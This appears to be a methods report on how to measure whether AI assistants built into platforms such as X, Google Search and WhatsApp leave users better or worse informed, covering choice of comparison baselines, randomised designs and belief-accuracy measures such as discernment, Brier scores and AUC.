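# Measuring whether a built-in AI assistant makes a platform's users better or worse informed

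## What an embedded assistant is and how it can change what people believe

An embedded assistant is an AI chatbot or answer feature built into a platform that people already use for other purposes, such as following the news or searching the web. Examples include Grok on the social network X, the summaries Google places above its search results, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. These products answer factual questions for billions of people, often while those people are making up their minds. Whether this leaves them better or worse informed is an open question.

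In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called Grok arguably a "net improvement" to X. He was referring to users who summon Grok expecting it to support a political belief and find that it contradicts them. Fact-checkers have also been collecting its mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models and counted 39 major errors in five months. In one, Grok mistook an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack in London.

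Buterin used "net" to compare X as it is with X as it would be without Grok. The same comparison, applied to beliefs, defines an assistant's net epistemic effect, which is the difference in the accuracy of users' beliefs between the platform with the assistant and the same platform without it, summed over everyone affected. No published study appears to have measured this for a whole platform.

Stories of good corrections don't establish whether an assistant makes users better informed. A screenshot of Grok contradicting a conspiracy theorist doesn't show whether he changed his mind, whether any of his readers had believed him, or whether another user would have corrected him ten minutes later. People also share such screenshots because they are satisfying, which makes them a poor sample.

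Lists of errors also have limits. Full Fact found 39 errors but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Its reporters asked only about claims they had already chosen to check, which are probably harder than what most users ask. They also reached the models through developer interfaces. OpenAI and Google both objected that ordinary users get a different product, and Google added that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest.

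An error rate would be better than a list. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that Grok answered 94% of queries incorrectly in a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. But the test asked chatbots to identify where excerpts from news articles came from, which is not what most people on X want to know. Even an accurately measured error rate on the right questions would not show whether an assistant makes its users better or worse informed, because that also depends on what they would have believed without it, which grading answers cannot measure. Suppose that an assistant is right 90% of the time and that everyone believes it. It makes its users worse informed if they would otherwise have been right 95% of the time, but if they would otherwise have been right half the time, even a much less accurate assistant would help them.

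### The main deployments

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and, according to DW, opened it to X's non-paying users in December 2024. More important for this report, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how, from 7 March 2025, users could tag Grok in any thread and receive a public reply. A user can type "@grok is this true?" under a post, and anyone can read the answer in the conversation, although the typical answer gets few readers.

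Google's AI Overviews work differently, because users don't have to address an assistant. A person types an ordinary search, and for some searches a written summary with a few links appears above the usual results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, report that Google began testing the feature on part of its US traffic on 22 March 2024, extended it to all US users on 15 May, and reached more than 100 countries that October. By May 2026 it had more than 2.5 billion users, according to Fortune (2026). Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, announced that Google had merged AI Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational search feature, into a single experience. An evaluation of the 2024 version therefore covers a product that Google no longer offers in that form.

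Meta AI answers mostly in private chats. By October 2025, more than a billion people were using it each month, according to company figures reported by the investor news service TheFly. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that people use the assistant most on WhatsApp and that its daily users had grown 60% since the company rebuilt it. It still has plenty of room to grow, since Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's apps together averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026.

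This assistant is much harder to study than Grok because its chats are private. Outside researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of Grok's public replies, but they cannot do the same with WhatsApp chats. Meta also now offers an incognito mode, and Zuckerberg said even Meta cannot see those conversations. But the same company can deploy an assistant both privately and publicly. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* describes a test on Threads, Meta's rival to X, in which users in five countries can tag Meta AI and get a public reply, much as X users do with Grok.

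All of these figures count people who used a feature or were shown it, not how many of them believe anything different as a result.

### Five routes to a changed belief

An embedded assistant most directly affects the beliefs of the asker, the user who puts a question to it and reads the reply. In May 2025, an AI-generated video circulated of an anaconda that seemed to be several hundred metres long. DW found that Grok described the video as real when users asked about it. Anyone who had doubted the video but trusted the reply ended up worse informed.

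Bystanders are users who see a public answer to someone else's question. Each answer has one asker but may have anywhere from zero to a million bystanders. The same month, an X user asked Grok about the television company HBO and received a reply about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no proof. (xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification".) The asker was presumably baffled, but the reply was also visible to people who had not chosen the question and had no particular reason to be on their guard.

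An embedded assistant can have an effect even without answering, because people may post differently when they expect a check. For example, a user might want to pass off a 2022 clip of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under missile attack. If he expects somebody to tag Grok within minutes and expose him, he may not post it, and his followers would not see the false claim. That benefit would not appear in any collection of Grok's replies. But it depends on Grok getting such cases right, and when Full Fact asked about a clip like this, Grok placed the fire in Tel Aviv. A poster who has noticed such failures might become bolder, and even tag Grok himself in the hope that it will endorse his claim.

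Another effect is displacement, in which the assistant takes the place of other sources of accuracy. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews cut daily traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. A reader who stops at the summary misses whatever the article would have added, and Wikipedia loses a visitor who might have fixed a mistake. Pichai says that Google's AI features send "billions of clicks to websites every week". That claim and the estimate can both be true, because he is counting clicks with the AI features in place, not comparing them with how many there would have been without them. On X, the similar worry is that Grok displaces Community Notes, the system in which volunteers write corrections that X shows publicly once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Indicator reports that activity there fell after Grok's arrival, but it is harder to tell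 whether Grok was the cause.

An assistant that draws effort and readers away from human fact-checkers may also erode the material its own accuracy depends on. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its own articles, Grok and the Gemini models now answered correctly in several cases, often citing those articles.

An assistant changes beliefs most slowly by changing users' unaided judgement, which is how well they tell true from false without consulting it. DW showed Grok an AI-generated image of a fire at an aircraft hangar, with visible flaws such as upside-down tail fins and physically impossible jets of water. Grok's answer missed these flaws and treated part of a TikTok watermark as a sign of authenticity. A user who learns from that answer will apply a bad rule to pictures they judge without Grok, such as those in a family group chat. An answer that pointed to the tail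 fins would have taught a useful habit. People who can always ask may also stop looking closely. Any of these changes could take months to show, so a study that ends after one conversation would miss them.

Public and private assistants share three of these routes: the asker's own reading, displacement, and the change in unaided judgement. Public answers also reach bystanders, while a private answer reaches other people only if someone passes it on. The expectation of being checked is probably strongest on a platform like X, where a correction would appear under the post itself, though posters on any platform might expect some readers to check in private. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal about Meta AI in WhatsApp by studying the people who use it, but a study of Grok that looks only at the people who tag it leaves out most of those it could affect.

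### Two possible outcomes, only one of them observed

Whichever route is at issue, the evaluator cannot observe the assistant's effect on an individual user. Suppose Ana, an X user, has seen the clip of the fire. She scores 1 if she ends up with the right belief about where it was filmed and 0 if she does not. The effect of Grok on Ana is her score if X offers her Grok minus her score if it does not. But she lives through only one of those situations, so the other score never exists.

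Statisticians call the two scores potential outcomes, and they get around the problem by comparing groups instead of trying to find the effect on one person. This works only if the groups are alike to begin with. Here is an invented population of 400 users, with both outcomes filled in as no real study could fill them in:

| | Right if X does not offer Grok | Right if X offers Grok |
|---|---|---|
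| 200 careful users, who ask Grok whenever they can | 80% | 70% |
| 200 casual users, who never ask | 40% | 40% |

Now suppose that X offers Grok to everybody, and that using it lowers the share of its users who are right by 10 percentage points. A researcher surveys people and finds that 70% of those who use Grok are right, compared with 40% of those who don't. Grok seems to raise accuracy by 30 points, but only because the people who choose to use it were already more likely to be right. This error is known as self-selection. It can also make a helpful assistant look harmful, if confused people ask the most.

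The same problem arises with real data. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) recounts a Pew Research Center analysis of 68,879 Google searches, in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of query than others, and people might have clicked less on those queries anyway.

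Randomisation removes the difficulty. If a coin flip decides whether each of the 400 users is offered Grok, the offer doesn't depend on how careful anyone is, so each group will contain, on average, 100 careful users and 100 casual ones. In the group with Grok, 70 careful and 40 casual users are right, which is 110 out of 200, or 55%. In the group without it, 80 careful and 40 casual users are right, or 60%. The difference, a loss of 5 percentage points, is the correct average effect of offering Grok to this population.

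Both figures are correct, because the assumed 10-point loss is the effect on people who ask Grok, while the 5-point loss is the average over everyone who is offered it. Researchers have to decide in advance which of these to estimate. The quantity they choose is called the estimand, and defining it exactly means specifying which effect, on whom, compared with what, and over what period. For example, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan chose to estimate the number of visits Wikipedia lost rather than the average percentage change per article, partly because publishers' revenue depends on total page views. "The average change over one month in how accurately US users of X judge that month's most-shared news claims, compared with X without Grok" is much closer to an estimand than "Grok improves X."

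Assigning Grok by coin flip relies on the assumption that each person's score depends only on whether that person has Grok. Public assistants violate this assumption because users assigned not to have Grok can still read the replies that other people summon. Some of Grok's effect then reaches the comparison group, so the experiment no longer compares a platform that has Grok with one that does not.

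These difficulties determine the order of the evaluator's work. The choice of comparison comes first, because "without the assistant" can mean several different platforms and the result may depend on which one is used. Next, the evaluator should settle on a measure of belief accuracy before any results arrive. It then makes sense to check what the assistant tells people and who sees it, since unread answers change no beliefs. Experiments can then estimate how much an answer changes its readers' beliefs, while randomised access and staggered rollouts can pick up effects on the live platform that a laboratory would miss. Only then can the evaluator combine the findings into a net figure, counting the losses from displacement against the gains. The last step is to ask who ran the evaluation, because the company that built the assistant often controls both the data and the decision to publish.

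## Choosing what to compare the platform with

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, and tested what they learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people with Google. Whether ChatGPT made people better informed therefore depends on the comparison group, and more data could not show that only one of these results is the true effect.

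The right comparison depends on what decision somebody has to make. A platform may be deciding whether to remove its assistant or only redesign it, and a regulator may be deciding whether to restrict it. The evaluator should compare the present platform with what users would have under the option being considered.

### The alternatives

The simplest comparison is with users who get no help, who see a doubtful post, have no assistant to ask, and scroll on. This baseline is easy to set up, because researchers only have to leave the comparison group alone, and it gives regulators a reasonable minimum standard. If people end up worse informed with the assistant than with no help, there is a good case for making the company fix or withdraw it. But the standard is low, because an assistant can meet it and still leave users worse informed than if they had looked for answers themselves. A company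 that reports only this comparison has therefore chosen one that favors its assistant.

Many people who lost the assistant would search the web instead, so search is a more realistic baseline for a decision about removal. It is also the natural baseline for Google, which has to decide whether to put a written answer above its links. But searching can mislead people too. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to search online could increase their belief in false claims. Someone who turns from Grok to Google today will also often read an AI Overview, so the comparison is partly between two AI systems. On PsyPost, researchers describe an experiment in which everyone used Google and the only difference was whether they learned from ordinary results or from an AI Overview. Those who used the overview gained shallower, though not necessarily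 less accurate, knowledge, which suggests that search with an overview and search without one are different baselines.

Some decision-makers want to compare the assistant with a more specific alternative. An election office, for example, might want to know whether a chatbot would serve voters better than the guide it already publishes. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher made this comparison with Californian voters in 2024, giving some a traditional digital guide and others a chatbot with access to the official guide's information. The chatbot improved voters' ability to answer in-depth questions.

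On X, the human alternative to the assistant, Grok, is a Community Note. A platform deciding whether to invest in an assistant or in its volunteers needs this comparison, but few posts display a note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Months later, 84.4% of these posts had no note of any kind and 3.3% displayed one. Only 55 had displayed a note before the first request to Grok. For the other posts, an evaluator who compares Grok with a note is using an alternative that was not displayed when a user first asked.

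X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post, even when raters find them helpful. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. If those verdicts are roughly right, about half of the people asking were doubting something accurate, and X would not have shown them a note confirming it.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. X has also let bots draft notes since June 2025, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight bots now write half of the notes. Human raters still decide which drafts the public sees, so anyone comparing Grok with "human corrections" has to say whether that term includes notes that bots wrote and people approved.

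A company that intends to keep its assistant and improve it needs a different baseline, which is the same assistant with other instructions. This comparison is easy to randomise and holds nearly everything else constant, so designers can learn which features matter. In *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when the researchers dropped the instruction to persuade or asked for replies roughly half as long. When they stopped the AI from using facts, the reduction was about 7 points smaller. Such comparisons are much less useful to a regulator, because a company could pick the better version in every test and still leave people worse informed than they would be without the assistant.

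A rival assistant is the right baseline for a platform choosing a supplier, or for a regulator who wants to know what accuracy is achievable, though the better of two assistants may still be poor. The choice of supplier could matter a good deal. *@Grok Is This True?* compares Grok with Perplexity, an AI search service whose bot also answers questions on X. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called a claim true and the other called it false. An evaluator can't simply survey each bot's users, because that would partly compare Republicans with Democrats. Wack and Warren cite evidence that the people who ask Grok lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic.

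The remaining baseline is the platform as it was before launch. The data already exist, and no users have to be denied the assistant. A regulator reviewing a past launch may have little else to go on. But X let users tag Grok in March 2025 and let bots draft Community Notes three months later, so a simple comparison of early 2025 with early 2026 would mix Grok's effects with those of the bots and of changes in the news and in who uses X. The old platform is also a poor guide to what would happen if X removed Grok now, because some volunteers who had stopped writing notes might never return, and users who had got used to asking an AI could ask another one.

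### A chatbot against a search engine

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares chatbots with search in unusual detail. The institute first surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and weighted the answers to match the population. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote.

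The researchers then recruited 2,858 other people for a series of randomised trials on four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on a seven-point scale, researched two randomly chosen topics, and then rated the statements again. In the main trial, some did their research with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others used internet search without AI features. Each participant's other two topics served as controls. People may change their ratings just because they are seeing a statement again, but that should happen on all four topics, so any extra change on the researched topics is probably due to the research.

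Research produced extra movement in the right direction, raising belief in true statements and lowering belief in false ones. The estimated effect was 0.26 on the log-odds scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in points on the seven-point scale. The difference between chatbot and search was only 0.02, with a 95% interval from -0.09 to 0.13. A separate set of trials compared GPT-4o under its default instructions with versions told to be persuasive or sycophantic, and knowledge rose to a similar extent there too.

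Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge "to the same extent" as search, but their data don't support a claim that strong. A small estimated difference does not show that two tools are equivalent, since a noisy study can easily produce one by chance. The researchers therefore defined a zone from -0.05 to 0.05 within which they would treat a difference as practically zero. Under the usual rule, set out in *Making 'null effects' informative*, researchers accept equivalence only if the whole 95% interval lies inside the zone, and remain undecided if only part of it does. Here the interval extends beyond both ends of the zone. Luettgau and colleagues reverse the rule by treating this as evidence of equivalence. By that reasoning, a less precise study would have supported equivalence more strongly, because its interval would have been even wider.

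The uncertainty isn't trivial either, because the interval allows for one tool to be better by half the research effect of 0.26, or for the other to be better by about a third of it. The interval is this wide partly because only 1,147 of the 2,858 participants were in the comparison with search, while the rest were in the trials of different instructions. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so fitting this one inside the zone would take about five times as many people, even if the estimated difference were exactly zero.

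The trial rules out the possibility that using a chatbot eliminated the benefit of doing research. In that case, the difference would have been around 0.26, which is well outside the interval. So people learned from both tools, and a large gap between them looks unlikely.

Applying this result to embedded assistants requires further assumptions. Participants researched assigned topics, whereas users of X choose their own questions, often about a post that is a few hours old. The chatbots were 2024 models and did not include Grok. The researchers note that newer models can typically search the web, and that most search engines now include AI summaries, so the kind of search their comparison group used is becoming hard to find. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the same work, adds that the sessions were short and the trials covered a single country.

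### When users would have done different things

An experiment like this one gives everyone in the comparison group the same alternative, but if a real platform removed its assistant, some users would search, some would do nothing, and a few would come across a note.

The same problem arises in evaluating Head Start, a publicly funded US preschool programme for disadvantaged children. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2015) estimates that about a third of participants would otherwise have attended a competing preschool. The programme did more for the children who would not have. Its effect compared with no preschool therefore differs from its effect compared with what the children would otherwise have done, and later slides by Kline and Walters list the two as separate things a researcher might want to estimate.

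The same arithmetic applies to an assistant. In this invented example, 70% of users judge a claim correctly if they have the assistant:

| What the user would do without the assistant | Right without it | Right with it | Effect in points | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 70% | +10 | 50% |
| Search | 70% | 70% | 0 | 40% |
| Read a human note | 75% | 70% | -5 | 10% |

Depending on the row, the assistant helps, makes no difference or does harm. The average effect on this group of users is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (-5), or +4.5 points. A platform considering switching the assistant off would need this figure.

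The average depends heavily on the shares in the last column. With these accuracy figures, it turns negative only if more than twice as many users would have read a note as would have done nothing. That seems very unlikely on X. Posts with a displayed note made up 3.3% of Wack and Warren's sample and received only 5.3% of the likes, so 10% looks high for the share of users who would have read a note, even allowing for the popularity of posts that get notes. The split between doing nothing and searching is much less certain. For every 10% of users who move from the first row to the second, the average falls by one point.

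The table also makes the simplifying assumption that the users in each row are otherwise alike. People who would have searched are probably more careful than people who would have scrolled on, and they may also get more out of the assistant. The 60% figure should therefore describe people who would have done nothing, not a random sample of users whom a researcher has forbidden to look anything up. When researchers assign the alternative, as Luettgau and colleagues did, their trial cannot supply the shares in the last column. To measure those shares, researchers have to take the assistant away from randomly chosen users and see what they do.

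### Whose beliefs, which claims and how long after

Even after researchers choose a comparison, the size of the effect they report can depend on whose beliefs they include. If an assistant helps, a company will be tempted to advertise the effect on people who use it, while a critic will be tempted to quote the smaller average effect on everyone who is offered it.

An average over requests gives more weight to the most active users than an average over users does. In a sample of Grok conversations from spring 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users had asked only one question, while the most active 1% accounted for 8.6% of all activity. More than half of the prompts were not in English, so a study of English speakers would miss them. Bystanders, who read replies to other people's requests, are harder to include. The median reply had 44 views, so a study of typical replies would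 find few bystanders, but a handful of widely read replies could still produce much of the total effect.

Convenient samples may leave out the people of most interest. Only 2.7% of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trials were over 65, whereas people aged 65 or older made up nearly 23% of the weighted sample in the institute's national survey. Fewer than 6% of the trial participants had never used a chatbot.

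The evaluator also has to choose the claims. One option is to sample those that users ask the assistant about, which suits a study of askers. Another is to sample the claims that circulate most widely, whether or not anybody questions them, which suits a study of the whole platform. Either way the sample needs true claims as well as false ones. If every claim in a test were false, an assistant that called everything false would get full marks, and its users would learn to doubt accurate news. The answer key needs checking as well. Luettgau and colleagues scored as true a statement that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. Renewables supply about half of the country's electricity but a much smaller share of its energy, so a participant who discovered this and disagreed would have counted as worse informed. (How to score beliefs is the subject of the next section.)

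An evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each claim. A mistaken belief about a football transfer does less damage than one about a medicine, and a claim that ten million people see matters more than one that reaches fifty. There is no neutral way to trade these off. Even equal weighting is a choice, and an odd one for a platform where a few posts get most of the attention. An evaluator can publish the weights before seeing the results, then report whether other reasonable weights would change the sign of the effect.

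The same comparison can give different results depending on when users are tested. Churina and colleagues tested 961 Americans who had used an AI fact-checking system, searched for themselves or read unrelated news. Immediately afterwards, people who had seen the system's written verdicts judged 84% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for those who searched and 59% for those who read the news. Ten days later, when they judged new claims without the system, the figures were 61%, 77% and 61%, respectively.

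So the AI looks best on the day but no better than unrelated news ten days later. This comparison is fairly solid because the researchers randomised those two groups together. The apparent advantage of searching is less certain, because they recruited the search group afterwards and only 46% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67% or more in the other groups. Those who returned may have been unusually diligent. On the original claims, some of the AI's benefit lasted. The group that had seen its verdicts started 27 points ahead of the news group and was still 8 points ahead after ten days.

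The right delay depends on when people will use the belief. For a voter who asks about a candidate on the way to the polling station, a same-day test is appropriate. To measure whether people are getting better at judging news in general, an evaluator has to wait weeks or months, then test them on new claims without the assistant.

The effect of having the assistant at all is different from the effect of one more person using it. A regulator considering a ban needs to know the first, while a platform deciding whether to promote the assistant to non-users needs to know the second. The two can differ widely when answers are public. The first person to tag Grok under a false post may prompt a correction that everyone reading the thread can see, while the twentieth prompts a near-copy of it. Multiplying the effect of the first request by the number of requests would then greatly overstate the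 total benefit.

Comparing posts on the same platform can miss a harm that affects all of them. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of times users tagged Grok under a post did not predict whether the post later received a helpful Community Note. However, Indicator describes a paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's launch and found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after it. These findings could both be right. A volunteer who gives up because Grok exists stops writing notes on every post, including those where nobody has tagged it, so comparing heavily and lightly tagged posts would not reveal the loss.

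## Measuring whether beliefs are accurate

An evaluator needs a measure that improves when people become better informed and worsens when they become worse informed. It needs to cover belief in true claims as well as false ones, because counting only the false claims people believe would reward an assistant that called everything false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, add that true news is far more common on social media than false news, so an intervention that lowers belief in both could do more harm than good while appearing to succeed.

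Hoes, Aitken and colleagues ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong for *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). Familiar remedies such as fact-checks and media literacy tips corrected some false beliefs, but they also made people more sceptical, including about accurate information.

### Building the test

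A study of a whole platform needs to collect widely seen claims, and the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback has shown one way to do this. For its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts on five topics, including migration, health and the war in Ukraine, from six platforms in four EU countries. They then drew 500 posts at random for each platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be chosen, and professional fact-checkers assessed each one.

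Researchers have to turn each post into a claim that is either true or false before they can use it as a test question. For example, "Look what they have done to our city" could become "This video shows Tel Aviv in June 2025". People who haven't seen the assistant's answers should decide whether each claim is true, and they should finalize the answer key before anyone takes the test. Otherwise, a researcher who finds that the assistant did badly on some claims may conclude that those claims were ambiguous all along.

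Some claims are ambiguous, and professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree. Dropping every disputed claim makes the answer key more reliable, but it leaves only easy cases, on which an assistant is likely to look its best. It seems better to keep the disputed claims, mark them in advance, and report the results with and without them.

Respondents can then say how likely each statement is to be true, from 0 to 100%. Many studies use a seven-point scale instead, which is easier to answer, but a 5 has no fixed meaning. A choice between "true" and "false" loses even more information, because someone who goes from 55% to 95% sure of a true claim would give the same answer. *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, by Guigon, Geay and Charpentier, makes a broader case for graded answers. It argues that people seldom have the time or knowledge to verify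 what they read, so a more realistic goal is for their confidence to match the strength of the evidence.

### Discernment and the Brier score

Guay and colleagues recommend discernment as the main outcome:

Discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

They also advise looking at the two averages separately, because discernment can rise by the same amount whether people come to believe true claims more or false claims less.

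The Brier score instead measures how far each answer is from the truth:

Brier score = average of (p − t)²

Here p is the probability a person gives to a claim, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and right scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so being 90% sure of a false claim scores 0.81, while being 60% sure of it scores 0.36. Honest answers also get the best expected score, so a person who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true does best by saying 70%.

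These two measures can disagree about whether an assistant helps. Imagine a sceptical assistant that makes its users doubt everything somewhat more, and false claims most of all. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all users give the same answers:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Belief in false claims | 0.40 | 0.25 |
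| Discernment (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Brier score if 50% of claims are true (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Brier score if 90% of claims are true (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.150 |

Without the assistant, each true claim adds (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total before averaging. With it, each adds (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, an increase of 0.07. For each false claim, the assistant reduces the amount added from 0.40² = 0.16 to 0.25² = 0.0625, a decrease of 0.0975. The decreases outweigh the increases when there are as many false claims as true ones, but when there are nine true claims for every false one, the increases are much larger and the assistant leaves people worse informed. The break-even point is reached when about 58% of claims are true.

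Discernment doesn't depend on the mix of true and false claims, because it averages the two separately. Researchers who reported only discernment would conclude that this assistant helps, whatever mix its users read.

The share of claims that are false in real feeds appears to be well below the roughly 42% at which the sceptical assistant would start to do good. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) estimates that misinformation made up about 11% of posts on X, weighted by how many people saw them, and about 2% on LinkedIn. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found the highest share on TikTok, about 25% in October 2025. These figures are a rough guide to the mix of claims, because the posts came from contentious topics and a post that isn't misinformation may make no factual claim.

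People ask about a different mix of claims. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post in Wack and Warren's sample, it judged the post to be true about half the time. If those verdicts are roughly right, the 50% row of the table applies, and the same sceptical assistant would improve the Brier score on these claims. It could therefore help people with the claims they ask about and mislead them about the rest of their feed. Whether it does depends on how far the scepticism spreads. The evaluator should use the mix of claims that users check if users become more doubtful only about those claims, or the mix in the whole feed if a few debunkings make them doubt everything they scroll past.

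If 89% of the claims in a feed are true, a 20-claim test drawn from it at random would contain about two false claims, too few to measure anything well. The evaluator can instead include a larger share of false claims and then weight the results to match the feed's real mix. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state such weights in a preregistration, a public plan filed before the study begins.

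The Brier score shouldn't be reported alone either. Suppose that 90% of claims are true and that someone who can't tell true claims from false ones answers "90%" to every one. Their score is 0.090, better than the 0.097 of users without the assistant in the example, even though their discernment is zero. Knowing that most claims are true has some value, but it isn't what most people mean by being well informed. An evaluator should therefore publish the Brier score, discernment, and the two averages used to calculate discernment.

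### The argument over difference scores

Some psychologists think subtracting average ratings is a mistake. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) model respondents who are equally good at telling true from false but use a seven-point scale differently. Those who use the whole scale get a discernment score of 0.997 points, while those who answer mostly 1 or 7 get 2.180. An assistant that only made people answer more decisively could therefore appear to double their discernment.

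Higham and colleagues prefer AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC uses only the order of the ratings, and it varied by just 0.019 across the model's three ways of using the scale.

The choice of measure has changed conclusions about real interventions. After people played *Bad News*, a game meant to protect players against fake news, their ratings of fake posts fell more than their ratings of true ones, which looks like better discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, AUC had barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, later applied similar methods to 33 experiments on such games and videos, with 37,025 participants,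 and found that the games and videos improve people's ability to tell true from false. Sander van der Linden worked on both the original *Bad News* study and the 2026 meta-analysis, so he isn't a neutral judge. Researchers on both sides now largely agree on how to measure discernment but disagree about whether the games improve it.

A single experiment can also find a significant improvement on one measure and not on another. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught Americans about common persuasion tactics and then had them rate 20 claims each. Compared with no training, discernment rose by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = .39), while AUC rose from 76% to 80%, which was narrowly significant (p = .047). The results differ partly because the researchers corrected only the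 first p-value for multiple comparisons. They had named discernment as their main outcome in advance and reported that it had not significantly improved, but a company that chose its measure after seeing the results could have reported a success.

AUC is a good check on discernment, but it can't replace the Brier score here. Someone who gives every true claim 51% and every false claim 49% has a perfect AUC despite being unsure about all of them. In the example of the sceptical assistant, users always rate true claims above false ones, so AUC would be perfect both with and without the assistant and wouldn't reflect the users' lost belief in true claims.

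None of these measures will reveal partisan bias unless the test includes true and false claims that favour each side. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, distinguish between the ability to tell true claims from false ones, a general readiness to accept claims, and "myside bias", a greater readiness to accept claims that suit one's own views. Without that mix of claims, a test cannot separate the three. If all the false claims flattered Republicans, for example, an assistant that simply made people less Republican would seem to make them better informed.

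### Problems with the answers

Respondents may know the truth and still give the answer that favors their party. Paying for accuracy discourages this, and if the payment depends on the Brier score, respondents can expect to earn the most by reporting their true confidence. But payment also gives them a reason to look up the answers. If people without the assistant consult a chatbot in another tab, the comparison becomes much less informative about the assistant's effect. Small payments and a request to answer from memory should reduce this, and a few questions so obscure that a correct answer suggests cheating would help detect it. These measures should target only look-ups that the test prompts, since looking things up in ordinary life is part of the baseline.

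If a tenth of respondents in each group click answers at random, measured discernment shrinks by about a tenth, and so does any measured effect on it. Researchers can use attention checks to remove these people, preferably before anyone has used the assistant. If they remove people afterwards, the groups may no longer be comparable, because a long conversation with a chatbot can tire some people enough to fail the checks.

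Participants may also work out what the researchers hope to find. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) told people who had received corrections that they had seen "many true and false news" items before measuring their beliefs. That hint could have made them more suspicious, which alone would raise their scores if most of the items were false. The paper is inconsistent about this, describing all six items as fake news in one place and as a mix of true and false in another. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every group the same wording and including enough true claims that doubting everything doesn't raise scores.

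Dropout matters most when researchers test people again later. About half of the people Jaidka and colleagues assigned to a group took part in the follow-up a week later. If people who disliked the chatbot were less likely to return, results from those who did return would be misleading about its effect. Evaluators should compare return rates and starting scores across groups, then check whether plausible guesses about the missing people would change the result.

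Satisfaction ratings, clicks and shares are poor substitutes for a survey of users' beliefs, though they are easier for platforms to use because they already collect them. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at telling true from false. Clicks are ambiguous, since a reader might open a source because the answer was useful or because it looked wrong.

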